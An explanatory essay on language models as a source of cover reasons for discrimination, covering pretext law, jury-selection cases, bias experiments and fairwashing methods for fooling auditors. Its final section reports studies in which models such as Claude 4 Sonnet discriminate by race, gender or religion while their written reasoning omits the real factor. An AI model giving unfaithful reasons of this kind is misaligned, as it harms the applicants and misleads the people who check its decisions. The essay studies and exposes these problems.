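# Language models as a source of cover reasons for discrimination

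## What a pretext is and what a language model changes

Anti-discrimination law forbids employers, landlords, lenders and many others from refusing people because of traits such as race, sex, age, religion or disability. People who discriminate this way rarely admit it and usually give a neutral reason instead. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write such reasons in seconds. They can also sort applicants themselves, and may do so by a forbidden trait while giving a neutral explanation.

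In a hypothetical case, a landlord reads an application for a flat, guesses the applicant's ethnicity from the name, and decides to refuse because of it. The landlord then has a chatbot draft a polite letter that gives the applicant's unstable income as the reason. Income is the *stated reason*, the one a decision-maker gives for a decision. Ethnicity is the *operative reason*, the one that produced the decision. Ethnicity is also a *protected characteristic*, a trait that the law forbids basing certain decisions on. A *pretext* is a stated reason that hides an unlawful operative reason.

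A pretext can be true. If the applicant is a freelancer whose income does vary from month to month, every sentence in the letter may be accurate. The letter is still a pretext if the landlord would have accepted the same applicant under a different name. A landlord who misreads a payslip and refuses for that reason alone has made an honest mistake, so the reason is wrong but not a pretext.

Decision-makers do not always have to give a reason. Under traditional at-will employment, the usual arrangement in the United States, workers have no right to know why an employer fired them, as the *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* points out. Decision-makers often give a reason later, when an agency or a court asks for one.

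### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The landlord's refusal is *disparate treatment*, which means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. A pretext is useful because it hides the intent or motive that the claimant must prove. The rule protects majority and minority groups alike. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled for a mostly white group of firefighters who sued after their city threw out the results of a promotion exam because of racial gaps in the scores.

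*Disparate impact* is harm to a group from a neutral rule that lacks an adequate justification, and a claimant does not have to prove intent. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, once a claimant shows that a hiring practice favours one group, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. The employer can still lose by refusing an alternative that would meet the same need with less harm. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* describes similar protections in housing, credit and federal funding, and doubts since *Ricci* about whether disparate impact rules are constitutional.

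### Three routes to a cover reason

The landlord in the example took the simplest route, *requested cover*. The decision-maker knows the real motive, makes the decision, and then asks for a reason that hides the motive. The request doesn't have to reveal the motive, because a request for a courteous letter about income looks the same whether or not income had anything to do with the refusal.

A busier landlord might instead give a chatbot a pile of applications and a criterion for sorting them, then sign whatever reasons it returns. This is *unchecked adoption*, in which the decision-maker sets the criterion and adopts the model's reasons without checking them against the files. Any unlawful motive lies in the choice of criterion, which may name a protected characteristic or stand in for one. The landlord may not know whether the individual reasons are true. Something close to this happened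 in the US government in 2025, when officials used ChatGPT to pick out humanities grants about race, sex or ethnicity, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The National Endowment for the Humanities ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, according to McMahon (2026), *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. The case is an imperfect match because those officials were sorting projects by subject, while the landlord sorts people.

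On the remaining route, *model bias*, the landlord may have no bad motive. Experiments have found that ethnic cues in names can shift a chatbot's ratings of job applicants. A landlord might ask for an honest ranking, and the model might mark an applicant down because of the name but give unstable income as the reason. If the landlord finds that sensible and passes it on, the explanation may mislead the landlord as well as the applicant.

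People can move from one route to another. A landlord might start out in good faith, notice that the chatbot keeps rejecting applicants from the same group, and continue because they like the result. That landlord is no longer just a victim of a biased tool. The route matters because it affects whether the motive is in the user's mind, in the criterion, or possibly not in the user at all.

### A cheat sheet from the 1990s

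Lawyers had ready-made neutral reasons long before chatbots. In American jury selection, each side may remove some prospective jurors with *peremptory strikes*, which ordinarily need no explanation. Since *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), however, a prosecutor may not strike a juror because of race. If the defence makes an initial case that race played a part, the prosecutor must offer a race-neutral explanation, and the judge then decides whether it was the actual reason. The explanation need not be persuasive or even plausible, only neutral on its face. A prosecutor who kept a few neutral phrases ready could therefore always get as far as the judge's final decision.

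As late as 1995, the North Carolina Conference of District Attorneys supplied such phrases at training sessions, in a one-page handout titled "BATSON Justifications: Articulating Juror Negatives". Berger (2023), in *State v. Tucker*, quotes all ten of its headings. They included inappropriate dress, physical appearance, age, attitude, body language, monosyllabic answers and an undisclosed criminal history. The tenth was a catch-all for any other sign of defiance, sympathy with the defendant or antagonism to the state.

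The North Carolina Supreme Court has read this handout in two opposed ways. In *State v. Clegg*, Hudson (2022) called it a "cheat sheet". The prosecutor in that case had struck two Black women, Viola Jeffreys and Gwendolyn Aubrey, citing their body language and failure to look at him. He also said Aubrey had answered "I suppose" when he asked whether she could be fair and impartial, but the transcript showed that she had been asked whether she could focus on the trial. He later explained that the challenge had flustered him. Hudson cited the handout as a historical reason for courts to be suspicious of vague claims about body language, not as proof that this prosecutor had used it. The court found the strike of Aubrey discriminatory and vacated the conviction.

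Less than two years later, the same court viewed the handout much more favorably. Russell Tucker, whom a jury had sentenced to death in 1996, argued that his prosecutor had used the handout to justify striking three Black jurors. The prosecutor did cite one juror's body language and another's "monosyllabic" answers, but also said that two of the three had fallen asleep in court and that the third had concealed a conviction. Berger wrote for the majority that the handout did little more than restate grounds that earlier courts had accepted, and that owning a copy raised no inference of discrimination. Berger contrasted it with the manual in an earlier Supreme Court case, *Miller-El v. Dretke*, in which a district attorney's office had openly set out its reasoning for keeping minorities off juries. Tucker lost mainly because he had raised the claim too late and had never established an initial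 case of discrimination, so the court did not decide whether the prosecutor's explanations were pretexts.

Training slides in the UNC School of Government's *Basics of Batson Challenges* (2025) still present the two passages together. They are easier to reconcile than they look. Berger is right that a list of lawful grounds is useful to an honest prosecutor, but it is just as useful to a dishonest one, and the list alone doesn't show which kind of prosecutor used it. The list's title gives some support to Hudson's view, since it concerns answering objections rather than choosing jurors. Someone also wrote "Don't use gender/race reasons in NC" on one copy, which could be read equally well as advice to obey the law or as advice on what to say aloud.

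Tucker conceded that there are good reasons to strike almost anyone from a jury. Almost every tenant's or job applicant's file also contains something a decision-maker could object to, so a valid ground for rejection proves little about what drove the decision. People could already use such grounds as cover reasons before chatbots existed.

### What a model adds

The biggest change is probably that a language model can tailor the reason to the person. The handout offered the same ten grounds for every juror, and the prosecutor still had to match one to a person, in court and under pressure. In *Clegg* this went wrong, because one reason rested on a misremembered answer and the other was so vague that the prosecutor applied it to two women at once without describing what either had done. A language model given the whole file can cite a particular gap in employment or late payment, and a reason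 like that has none of the vagueness that made Hudson suspicious.

Using a language model also has drawbacks for the person seeking cover. Others can check a specific reason against the file and against people who were accepted despite the same gap. Models also sometimes make up details.

Fluency matters too, though the evidence is indirect. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write short arguments for and against answers to 100 commonsense questions, and asked people to rate each answer's plausibility from 1 to 5. The arguments contained no new evidence, only descriptions of circumstances that would make an answer more or less likely. An argument against a correct answer cut its average rating by 1.39 points on one set of questions and 1.08 on the other. Arguments in favour had smaller effects, raising the ratings of wrong answers by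 a little under half a point and slightly lowering those of correct ones. When people saw both arguments, correct answers still lost about 0.7 points.

A refusal letter usually contains only the argument against the applicant, so the larger effect is the relevant one. But the raters were judging where a person might listen to the radio, not whether a person should get a flat. Palta and colleagues also did not test arguments by human writers, so their result does not show that a model's reasons persuade better than the ones a practised landlord could write. It does show that a plausible paragraph with no new facts can sway people, even on questions where they need no expert help.

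A language model also saves time in writing cover reasons, which matters mainly when there are many refusals. A landlord with a single flat can easily invent a worry about an applicant's income, and a chatbot saves perhaps a quarter of an hour. A company that turns away thousands of applicants a year could not easily write each of them an individual reason by hand, and would probably have sent a form letter. With a model, it can write a tailored paragraph for every refusal. It is less clear whether this helps to hide discrimination over the long run, because thousands of specific reasons also give an investigator thousands of decisions to compare.

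### What stays with the decision-maker

None of this changes the motive when someone asks a language model for a cover reason. A landlord who refused an applicant because of ethnicity did so before the chatbot wrote anything, and a better letter about income does not make income the real reason. Courts ask whether the stated reason was the actual one. In *Clegg*, Hudson relied on the Supreme Court's point that judging a juror strike is not an exercise in "thinking up any rational basis", and faulted the trial judge for weighing a justification the prosecutor had never offered.

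When the model itself is biased, it is unclear whose motive would count. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* considers the many people whose past decisions make up the training data, the developers who build and test the system, and the users. (The *developer* trains the model, the *vendor* sells a tool built on it, and the *deployer* uses it to decide about people.) Under the US Constitution, an accidental bias would not become intentional discrimination just because an employee noticed that a screening tool was picking more men. A claimant may then have to rely on disparate impact, which can apply to a deployer with no bad motive.

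Blaming the chatbot has so far gone badly for decision-makers who do have an unlawful motive. Autofit, a Texas seller of car parts, fired Daniela Melendez in October 2024, shortly after she told a colleague what she earned and the colleague asked management for a raise. The administrative assistant who dismissed her said that someone else had filled the job and that Melendez's performance was good. When the state unemployment office asked for the reason, the assistant sent a reply citing "serious breaches of confidentiality" and the sharing of pay details with colleagues. US labour law protects talk among colleagues about pay, so the company had put an unlawful reason in writing. The company later argued that Melendez had in fact taken credit for other people's sales. The assistant testified that ChatGPT had rephrased the reply and that she had pasted it in without reading it properly.

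In *Autofit Inc*, administrative law judge Steckler (2026) found the company's reasons pretextual. She did not believe that ChatGPT had added the part about pay on its own. Even if it had, she wrote, the assistant could have reviewed the text and taken that part out. The remedy included reinstatement and back pay, according to a summary by the law firm Parsons Behle, *“It Wasn’t Me, It Was ChatGPT” Doesn’t Fly*. The National Labor Relations Board's *Administrative Law Judge Decisions* lists the ruling as awaiting a decision by the Board, and it binds no other case unless the Board adopts it. The case concerned talk about pay rather than a protected characteristic, but Steckler's answer to the ChatGPT excuse does not depend on that difference.

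## How a neutral reason is fitted to a decision already made

A landlord who has decided to refuse an applicant because of their ethnicity still needs another reason to give in the refusal letter. The landlord could invent a fault but rarely has to, because almost every applicant has a real one.

### Why a true reason is nearly always available

Suppose a landlord compares two applicants for a flat, equally good overall, on k criteria, such as income, savings, references and the length of past tenancies. Suppose also that there are no ties and that each applicant has an even chance of leading on each criterion, independently of the others. The landlord can fault the rejected applicant on something unless that applicant leads on all k criteria. The chance of leading on all k is (1/2)^k, so the chance of trailing on at least one is 1 − (1/2)^k.

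The right-hand column below repeats the calculation for a stronger rejected applicant, who has a 70% chance of leading on each criterion.

| Number of criteria | Chance that an equally good applicant trails on at least one | Chance that a stronger applicant trails on at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | 97% | 83% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 97% |

If a landlord compares two equally good applicants on ten criteria, the one the landlord has already decided to reject does worse on five of them on average, and on three or more about 95% of the time. The landlord can then cite whichever weakness sounds most respectable.

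Real criteria overlap, which lowers these figures. People with high incomes tend to have savings too, so ten items on a form may be equivalent to only four or five independent ones. That still leaves a 94% to 97% chance that the rejected applicant is weaker on at least one. Some gaps are also too small to cite, since a landlord could not credibly refuse a tenant over a trivial difference in income. But the landlord can add criteria after reading the files and, if there are several other applicants, choose which one to compare with the rejected applicant. A language model can search a whole file for weaknesses in seconds. Finding a weakness is therefore poor evidence that the decision was honest.

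### False, irrelevant and selective reasons

The simplest pretext is a *false reason*. For example, a landlord writes that an applicant never sent a reference, although it is in the file. Anyone who can see the file can show that the reason is false, which makes this the riskiest choice for the landlord. A language model that makes up details can produce a false reason without the landlord noticing.

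A pretext can also be a true reason that played no part in the decision, like the freelancer's irregular income if the landlord never considered it before deciding. Checking the file won't expose this kind of pretext, because the reason in the letter is accurate. The applicant needs evidence of how the landlord decided, such as a message sent before anyone mentioned income.

With a *selective standard*, the stated reason is true and affected the decision, but the decision-maker applies it only to some people. A landlord worries about irregular income when the applicant belongs to one ethnic group but overlooks it when a freelancer from another group applies. The rejected applicant would have got the flat with either a steady salary or a different ethnicity. The landlord may sincerely believe that income explains the refusal, but comparing the applicants' files can show that ethnicity also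 mattered. Courts and investigators have developed ways of making this comparison.

### How people shift their standards

Psychologists have led people to apply standards selectively in the laboratory. In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) asked participants to play a construction company manager filling a senior job. Two candidates stood out, one with more education and the other with more experience. Some participants saw only the candidates' initials. Others saw a man's name and a woman's name, and the researchers varied which of the two had more education. Participants ranked the candidates and then wrote down what had mattered most.

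The law review article *Implicit Bias in the Courtroom* (2012) reports that 76% of participants preferred the more educated candidate when candidates were identified only by initials. The share was 75% when that candidate was a man and 43% when that candidate was a woman. The reasons participants gave also changed with their choices. About half ranked education above experience when they saw initials (48%) or a more educated man (50%), but only 22% did when the more educated candidate was a woman.

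It is reasonable to prefer experience in a construction manager, and nobody could tell from one participant's answer whether that person would still have preferred it if the man had been the better educated candidate. The discrimination shows only when the groups are compared. In the initials-only group, where participants did not know the candidates' gender, 76% chose the more educated candidate but only 48% ranked education above experience, so at least 28% chose that candidate without ranking education higher. Inferring bias from a reason that fits a choice badly therefore requires caution.

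*Implicit Bias in the Courtroom* describes a 2005 study in which Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen found similar flexibility in judgments of candidates for police chief. They varied whether each candidate, male or female, had formal education or street experience. Participants rated the importance of education at 8.27 on an 11-point scale when the man had it and at 7.07 when he lacked it. They also gave more weight to being family-oriented and having children when the man had those traits (6.21 against 5.08). An employer who wrote down the weights before opening any files would have less room to adjust them to suit a preferred candidate, but could still pick criteria that favour one group from the start.

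People can also keep the same standard but interpret the evidence differently. The same article describes an experiment by Laurie Rudman and Peter Glick in which participants judged equally competent, self-promoting men and women for a job that required cooperation. On a five-point scale, they rated the women's hireability at 2.84 and the men's at 3.52, and they faulted the women for poor social skills rather than incompetence. A vague criterion like social skills leaves room for bias even when its weight stays the same.

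John Darley and Paget Gross showed something similar in 1983 with a fourth-grade girl called Hannah. They told some participants that she was rich and others that she was poor. Participants who knew only this declined to judge her intelligence. Others also watched a deliberately ambiguous twelve-minute video of her answering questions. They took it as a sign that she was clever if they thought she was rich, and that she was not if they thought she was poor. The extra detail made people willing to judge, and they judged by the stereotype. A detailed paragraph from a chatbot might give a landlord the same unearned confidence, although these experiments did not test that.

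### Strategy or self-deception

*Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006) used college admissions to test whether participants in such experiments knowingly pick a reason to look good. In an earlier experiment, Princeton undergraduates had shifted their criteria to favour a Black applicant over a white one with the same score on the SAT, the standard admissions test. The researchers then asked people only to rank admissions criteria by importance, and gave them two sample résumés to illustrate the criteria. One applicant had better grades and the other had taken more advanced classes. When the Black applicant had the better grades, 77% of participants ranked grades above advanced classes, compared with 63% when the white applicant had them.

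These participants were not admitting anyone and did not expect to defend a choice, so a wish to justify a decision cannot easily explain the gap. Race seems to have affected the standard before there was any decision to justify. However, *Implicit Bias in the Courtroom* cautions that some participants may have deliberately chosen criteria they thought would help one group.

*Divided Minds, Divided Morals* (Payne and Cameron, 2010) reports that participants who had justified a biased choice in this way later had trouble remembering the criteria they had used. People who forget their original criteria may find the revised ones easier to believe.

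The admissions results also show that people can use such pretexts to favour different groups. Participants favoured men in the construction experiment and Black applicants in the admissions experiments, and in both they adjusted how they used an ordinary measure of merit to suit the person they preferred. A white college applicant and a woman applying to a building firm could therefore face the same kind of pretext.

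Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, found this pattern in jury selection. Participants chose which of two prospective jurors to strike, one familiar with police misconduct and the other sceptical of statistics. Race affected their choices, but they rarely mentioned it. Without a handout like the North Carolina prosecutors' or help from a chatbot, 96% gave one of those two traits as their most important reason, and they tended to focus on whichever trait belonged to the Black juror.

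Payne and Cameron discuss an objection that Hal Arkes and Philip Tetlock raised to the wider research on unconscious prejudice, that reaction-time tests may pick up sympathy for a group, or mere knowledge of a stereotype, rather than dislike. This objection has less force against the construction experiment, which changed only the names and measured whom people chose. A more serious limit is that the participants made hypothetical decisions, with no job to fill and no risk of a lawsuit. The experiments show how easily people shift their standards, but they do not measure how often employers or landlords do this.

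A person can ask a language model for a cover reason without realizing that it is one. A manager may prefer a male candidate, then come to feel that experience matters most, and ask a chatbot for a letter explaining this to the rejected female candidate. The manager tells the chatbot nothing false, and may believe every word of the letter.

### Who gets blamed when an algorithm discriminates

A decision-maker might also face less outrage by letting software make the choice. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, told American participants about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of its screening gave them low ratings. Half read that a human resources specialist had given the ratings, and half that a self-learning algorithm had. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged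 73.4 in the specialist group and 61.1 in the algorithm group. Participants also saw less prejudice behind the algorithm's ratings (59.4 against 74.7), and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in outrage.

The difference in outrage was not statistically significant among the first 240 participants, so the researchers registered a larger sample and recruited about 560 more. Five further studies, covering race, age and gender, all found the same effect, though it was fairly small in the largest, a British sample of 1,503 people. In another study, participants were less likely to find a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated. The company benefits less if people see prejudice behind the software. Participants were angrier when male programmers at a company known for sexism had built it.

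Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), one of whom had worked on the earlier research, reported the opposite result in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a human for the same discriminatory act. The conference abstract does not explain the reversal, so it would be rash to treat public leniency towards algorithms as settled.

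Even if people are more lenient, only someone who can say that the software decided benefits. That leniency might tempt an employer to adopt a chatbot's rankings without checking them. It doesn't help a landlord who made the decision personally and used the chatbot to write the letter, because the applicant still sees a human decision. Any leniency is also limited, since the outrage score was still 61 out of 100.

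### Fairwashing

Computer scientists have treated the search for a respectable reason as an optimisation problem. Many companies make decisions with a *black box*, a model whose workings outsiders can't see. To explain those decisions, they can build a much simpler model that imitates them and show people that instead. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that a dishonest company could choose an imitation that looks fairer than the original, a practice they called *fairwashing*.

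Their method, LaundryML, starts with a black box, a group of people who have complained, and the black box's decisions about them. It then searches for *rule lists* that reproduce those decisions. A rule list is a chain of if-then rules, read from the top until one applies, with a default answer at the end. LaundryML gives each list a score, and a lower score is better:

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λK

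*Disagreement* is the share of people for whom the rule list and the black box give different answers. *Unfairness* is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, so 0.13 means a gap of 13 percentage points. K is the number of rules. The company chooses β, between 0 and 1, to set how much appearing fair matters compared with matching the black box, and λ to set how heavily long lists are penalised. If the black box is unfair, the company can't eliminate both disagreement and unfairness, because a perfect copy would be just as unfair. For example, a list that refused everyone would have no unfairness, but it would disagree with the black box about every person the black box accepted.

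The researchers tried this on two standard datasets, generating 50 rule lists at each of 12 settings. They discarded every list more than half as unfair as the black box, then chose the remaining list that agreed with the black box most often. In the Adult Income data, from the 1994 US census, the black box predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The chosen list agreed with it on 90.8% of people and cut the gap between men and women from 0.13 to 0.058. In the ProPublica data on criminal offenders in Florida, the black box predicted who would reoffend. The chosen list cut the racial gap from 0.17 to 0.080, but agreed with the black box on only 74.8% of people.

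The researchers also ran an auditing tool that ranks factors by their influence on a model. In the income data, gender fell from second in the black box to last in the rule list. In the Florida data, race fell from fifth to thirteenth. These lower rankings would have reassured an auditor who examined only the rule list.

The Florida explanation would be hard to defend, however, because it gave the wrong answer for about one person in four, and some of those people could notice that the published rules should have given them a different decision. A company that has to answer only one person has an easier task. Aïvodji and colleagues also built a separate explanation for each rejected person, which had to match that person's result and look as fair as possible among similar people. With the strongest setting for fairness, they found an explanation with no measured unfairness for each of 2,634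 rejected women in the income data. For each of 285 Black people in the Florida data, they found one with no more than half the black box's unfairness. This test is as easy to pass as the one a refusal letter faces, since a rule that refused everyone similar would also match the person's refusal and treat the groups equally.

### Why a second group does not settle it

The 2019 rule lists agreed with the black box slightly less often on people outside the group that had complained. This suggested that fairwashing could be caught by testing whether an explanation still matched the black box on new people. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested that idea on four datasets and four types of black box. Their explanations were rule lists, decision trees and logistic regressions, which add up weighted factors. The logistic regressions showed less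 than half the black box's unfairness while agreeing with it on more than 92% of people in the income data, 96% in Portuguese bank-marketing data, 90% in Taiwanese credit-card data and 81% in the Florida data.

Some of those four figures are more impressive than others, because some black boxes had a much larger gap to hide. In the credit-card data, their rates of favorable predictions for men and women differed by only two or three percentage points. Fairwashing was possible in every case, but the explanations agreed least with the black boxes in the Florida data, where the racial gap was 24 to 28 points.

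When the researchers tested the explanations on people whose data had not been used to build them, the explanations' agreement with the black-box model and their apparent fairness stayed about the same. An auditor who tested them on a second group would catch only the few whose agreement dropped sharply. Many explanations also still worked when the black box was replaced with another model. One built for a neural network agreed with it 95% of the time, and agreed with three other types of model 93% to 95% of the time. A company could therefore often update its system and keep the old explanation, though some explanations failed to carry over at the required level of fairness.

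Fairwashing is possible because many simple models can imitate the same black box about equally well, and some of them look much fairer than others. Aïvodji and colleagues propose measuring that range by searching for the fairest-looking explanation at each level of agreement with the black box. If even the fairest accurate explanation looks nearly as unfair as the black box, there is little room for fairwashing. If the range is wide, an explanation can agree closely with the black box and still hide its unfairness. The range was wider for the income data than for the Florida data, which fits the earlier results.

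### From rule lists to written reasons

A landlord's letter, like an explanation built for one rejected person, has to account for only one refusal. Many reasons could do that, and the landlord can keep the one that looks best. A language model gives the landlord more reasons to choose from because it can draw on anything in the file, not just a fixed set of factors. The landlord also doesn't need a black box, because the model can explain a decision that a person made. When a language model makes the decision too, its explanation may leave out whatever swayed it, which is a separate problem.

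The faithfulness of a written reason is harder to measure than that of a rule list. An auditor can apply a rule list to every applicant and count how often it matches the real decisions. A sentence about "unstable income" cannot be applied this way, because it does not specify how much an income may vary or whether good references could make up for it. There is no agreed way to calculate how faithful such a sentence is, so an auditor cannot give it a figure like the 90.8% for the income data.

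A language model also usually writes about one file at a time and doesn't have to apply the same standard in the next letter. A landlord could refuse one freelancer for irregular income on Monday and accept another with equally irregular income on Tuesday. A rule list would treat the two alike unless another factor in its rules set them apart. Not having to be consistent makes each letter easier to write, but it also means the letters can contradict one another. If one letter rejected an applicant because their income had fallen below three times the rent in two of the last six months, anyone with access to the accepted tenants' files could check whether the landlord had held them to the same rule.

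## Models that decide by group and explain in neutral terms

A biased language model can give an applicant a cover reason without being asked for one. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its decision, but it may not be a *faithful explanation*, one that reports what produced the decision. Turpin and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this in 2023. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) explains their approach, which is to change a cue in the model's input and see whether the answer changes. If it does, and the reasoning never mentions the cue, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. Later researchers applied the same idea to hiring, lending and university admissions.

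### Identical résumés, different names

The natural way to check for discrimination is a *counterfactual test*, in which researchers change only the protected characteristic in a file and see whether the decision changes. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran this test on 111 real résumés from information technology workers. They gave each résumé names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white, male or female applicant, then had a language model screen it and decide whether to interview the applicant.

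Earlier researchers had found that models mostly stop discriminating in such tests when told not to. Karvonen and Marks tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of fair hiring principles. One forbade both favouring and penalising historically disadvantaged groups. The instructions worked when the models had no details about the employer. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, then showed gaps in interview rates of less than two percentage points.

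The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black applicants, although the anti-bias instructions had not changed. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Some combinations of model, employer and instruction produced gaps of up to 15 points.

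Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity taken from Meta's careers page, which might have explained the direction. Details from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

Removing names doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In another test, Karvonen and Marks left the names out and added membership of a college alumni group. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college can also signal prestige or region, so this result alone does not show that race was responsible. For better evidence, the researchers used a separate, artificial dataset to find patterns in the open-weight models' internal activity that distinguished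 Black from white people and men from women. They then shifted those patterns to a neutral midpoint while the models read the résumés. The gaps fell below 2.5 points, including in the college test, which would be surprising if the models had been responding only to prestige.

### The same facts, opposite verdicts

When the three commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the gap seen with Meta's details in the prompt disappeared. It came back when the instructions also said to accept only applicants in roughly the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for mentions of race or gender, both by keyword and by having GPT-4o read it, and found none.

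In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended Black and female applicants 10 to 11 points more often. Changing the applicant's apparent race or gender reversed its decision on 63 résumés, but none of its more extended reasoning about those résumés acknowledged race or gender.

In one pair, the model evaluated the same résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. The applicant had an electrical engineering degree and about 20 years of experience, mostly in military and government work. Both times, the model noted that this background might not suit a technology company and that the résumé's format could be more polished. It recommended interviewing Williams because her core skills were transferable, "despite some format issues". It rejected Baker partly because of an "outdated resume format" and his government and military experience.

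Baker could check his rejection against his file and find the criticisms fair, or at least arguable. Only a comparison with the Williams file shows that the model applied a selective standard, like the participants who changed their minds about education and experience when hiring a construction manager. One pair proves little, since the names differ in both race and gender and a borderline résumé might go either way by chance. The evidence of bias is that, across all the résumés, the reversals tended to go in the same direction.

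A model can also slant its reasoning by dwelling on some facts more than others. *Thought Branches* (2025) measured how individual sentences in a model's reasoning affected interview recommendations. For one résumé, the sentence with the most negative effect, 3.4 points, said only that the applicant was a managing member and chief technology officer, which a reader looking for prejudice would have no reason to flag.

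### Searching for factors the reasoning leaves out

Karvonen and Marks already suspected that race and gender affected models' decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for factors that nobody had thought to test. They looked for *unverbalized bias*, a factor that measurably changes a model's decisions but that the model does not cite in its written reasoning.

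The search starts by sorting the applications into ten groups by similarity and taking three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications and proposes factors that might affect a decision, such as gender, religion or writing style. It does not have access to the tested model's decisions or reasoning. For each factor, it writes instructions for producing two versions of an application, one that emphasises the factor and one that removes or reduces it. Another model checks that the two versions don't differ in any other important way. This check removed 42% of the proposed factors.

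Next, the model under test decides on the original applications. If it cites a factor in more than 30% of its responses, the search drops that factor, because the model already discloses it. The remaining factors go through the paired test, starting with 20 applications from each group and doubling that number at each stage.

Only pairs where the decision changes provide evidence. Suppose a model sees 1,000 pairs and changes its decision in 90 of them, accepting only the woman's version in 60 and only the man's version in 30. The woman's version then has an acceptance rate 3 percentage points higher. If gender made no difference, the 90 changes should split about evenly. *McNemar's test* measures how far they depart from an even split:

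(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

Chance would produce a result at least this lopsided about twice in 1,000 tries. That is strong evidence if gender was the only factor tested, but someone who tests dozens of factors will find some lopsided results by luck. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore used the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of factors tested. With 50 factors, the threshold would be 1 in 1,000, and this result would not meet it.

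Finally, the search checks the reasoning in the pairs where the decision changed and drops any factor that the model cites in more than 30% of them. Dismissing a factor as irrelevant counts as citing it, but repeating the applicant's details does not. The model may therefore still cite a bias classed as unverbalized in up to 30% of these pairs.

The researchers tested seven models on 1,336 pairings of résumés and job descriptions, 2,500 artificial loan applications and 1,500 artificial university applications. For each unverbalized bias, the table gives the range of effects, in percentage points, among the models that had it.

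| Task | Advantage for women | Advantage for racial or ethnic minorities | Other advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 2.8–5.1 (5 models) | 2.7–5.1 (5 models) | Spanish ability, 4.0 (1 model) |
| Loans | 1.5–2.8 (5 models) | 2.0–6.0 (2 models) | English proficiency, 2.1–4.8 (3 models); formal writing, 3.3–4.4 (2 models); minority religion, 3.7 (1 model) |
| University admissions | 2.6–6.0 (3 models) | 2.6–5.8 (4 models) | None |

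The religion result came from Claude Sonnet 4. In one pair, two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation, and the model approved one and rejected the other. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one application and as outweighed by good credit in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where religion changed the decision.

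To test the search, Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model biases, telling it to hide 40 and state 40 openly. The search found 34 of the hidden ones and correctly excluded all the open ones. It was also fairly consistent across five repeated runs on loans with one model, finding gender bias every time and a preference for proficient English four times.

The sizes of the effects are less certain. Arcuschin and colleagues describe them as lower bounds because their strict thresholds screen out borderline results. This makes sense for the number of biases but not for the size of each one. Reporting only the results that pass a strict threshold tends to select effects that chance has inflated, and stopping a test early when the evidence looks strong adds to the inflation. About a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero.

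Not every unmentioned factor is discriminatory, and the search can't be used to tell which ones are. A preference for formal writing in a loan application may be silly, but it does not favour a protected group unless formality is a proxy for something like national origin.

It also leaves out models that state their biases openly. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It sometimes cited a minority background as a point in a university applicant's favour, and it noted loan applicants' demographic details but called them irrelevant. It had no unverbalized biases in admissions, largely because it mentioned so much, but the underlying biases remained. Someone reviewing Grok's reasoning would at least have seen that race had come up.

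### Which groups the models favour

In a much larger study, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) found race and gender preferences in a similar direction to these results. They tested 29 models on artificial candidates for 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment, and stated each candidate's sex, race and disability status outright. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others. These are relative differences, so a model that picked 100 of the men would pick about 113 of the women.

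In earlier experiments, researchers sent matched applications to human employers, who gave 32% fewer positive responses to Black applicants and 41% fewer to disabled ones, and favoured women by 4%. The models instead favoured Black applicants. They also disadvantaged disabled applicants less than the employers did, and favoured women more.

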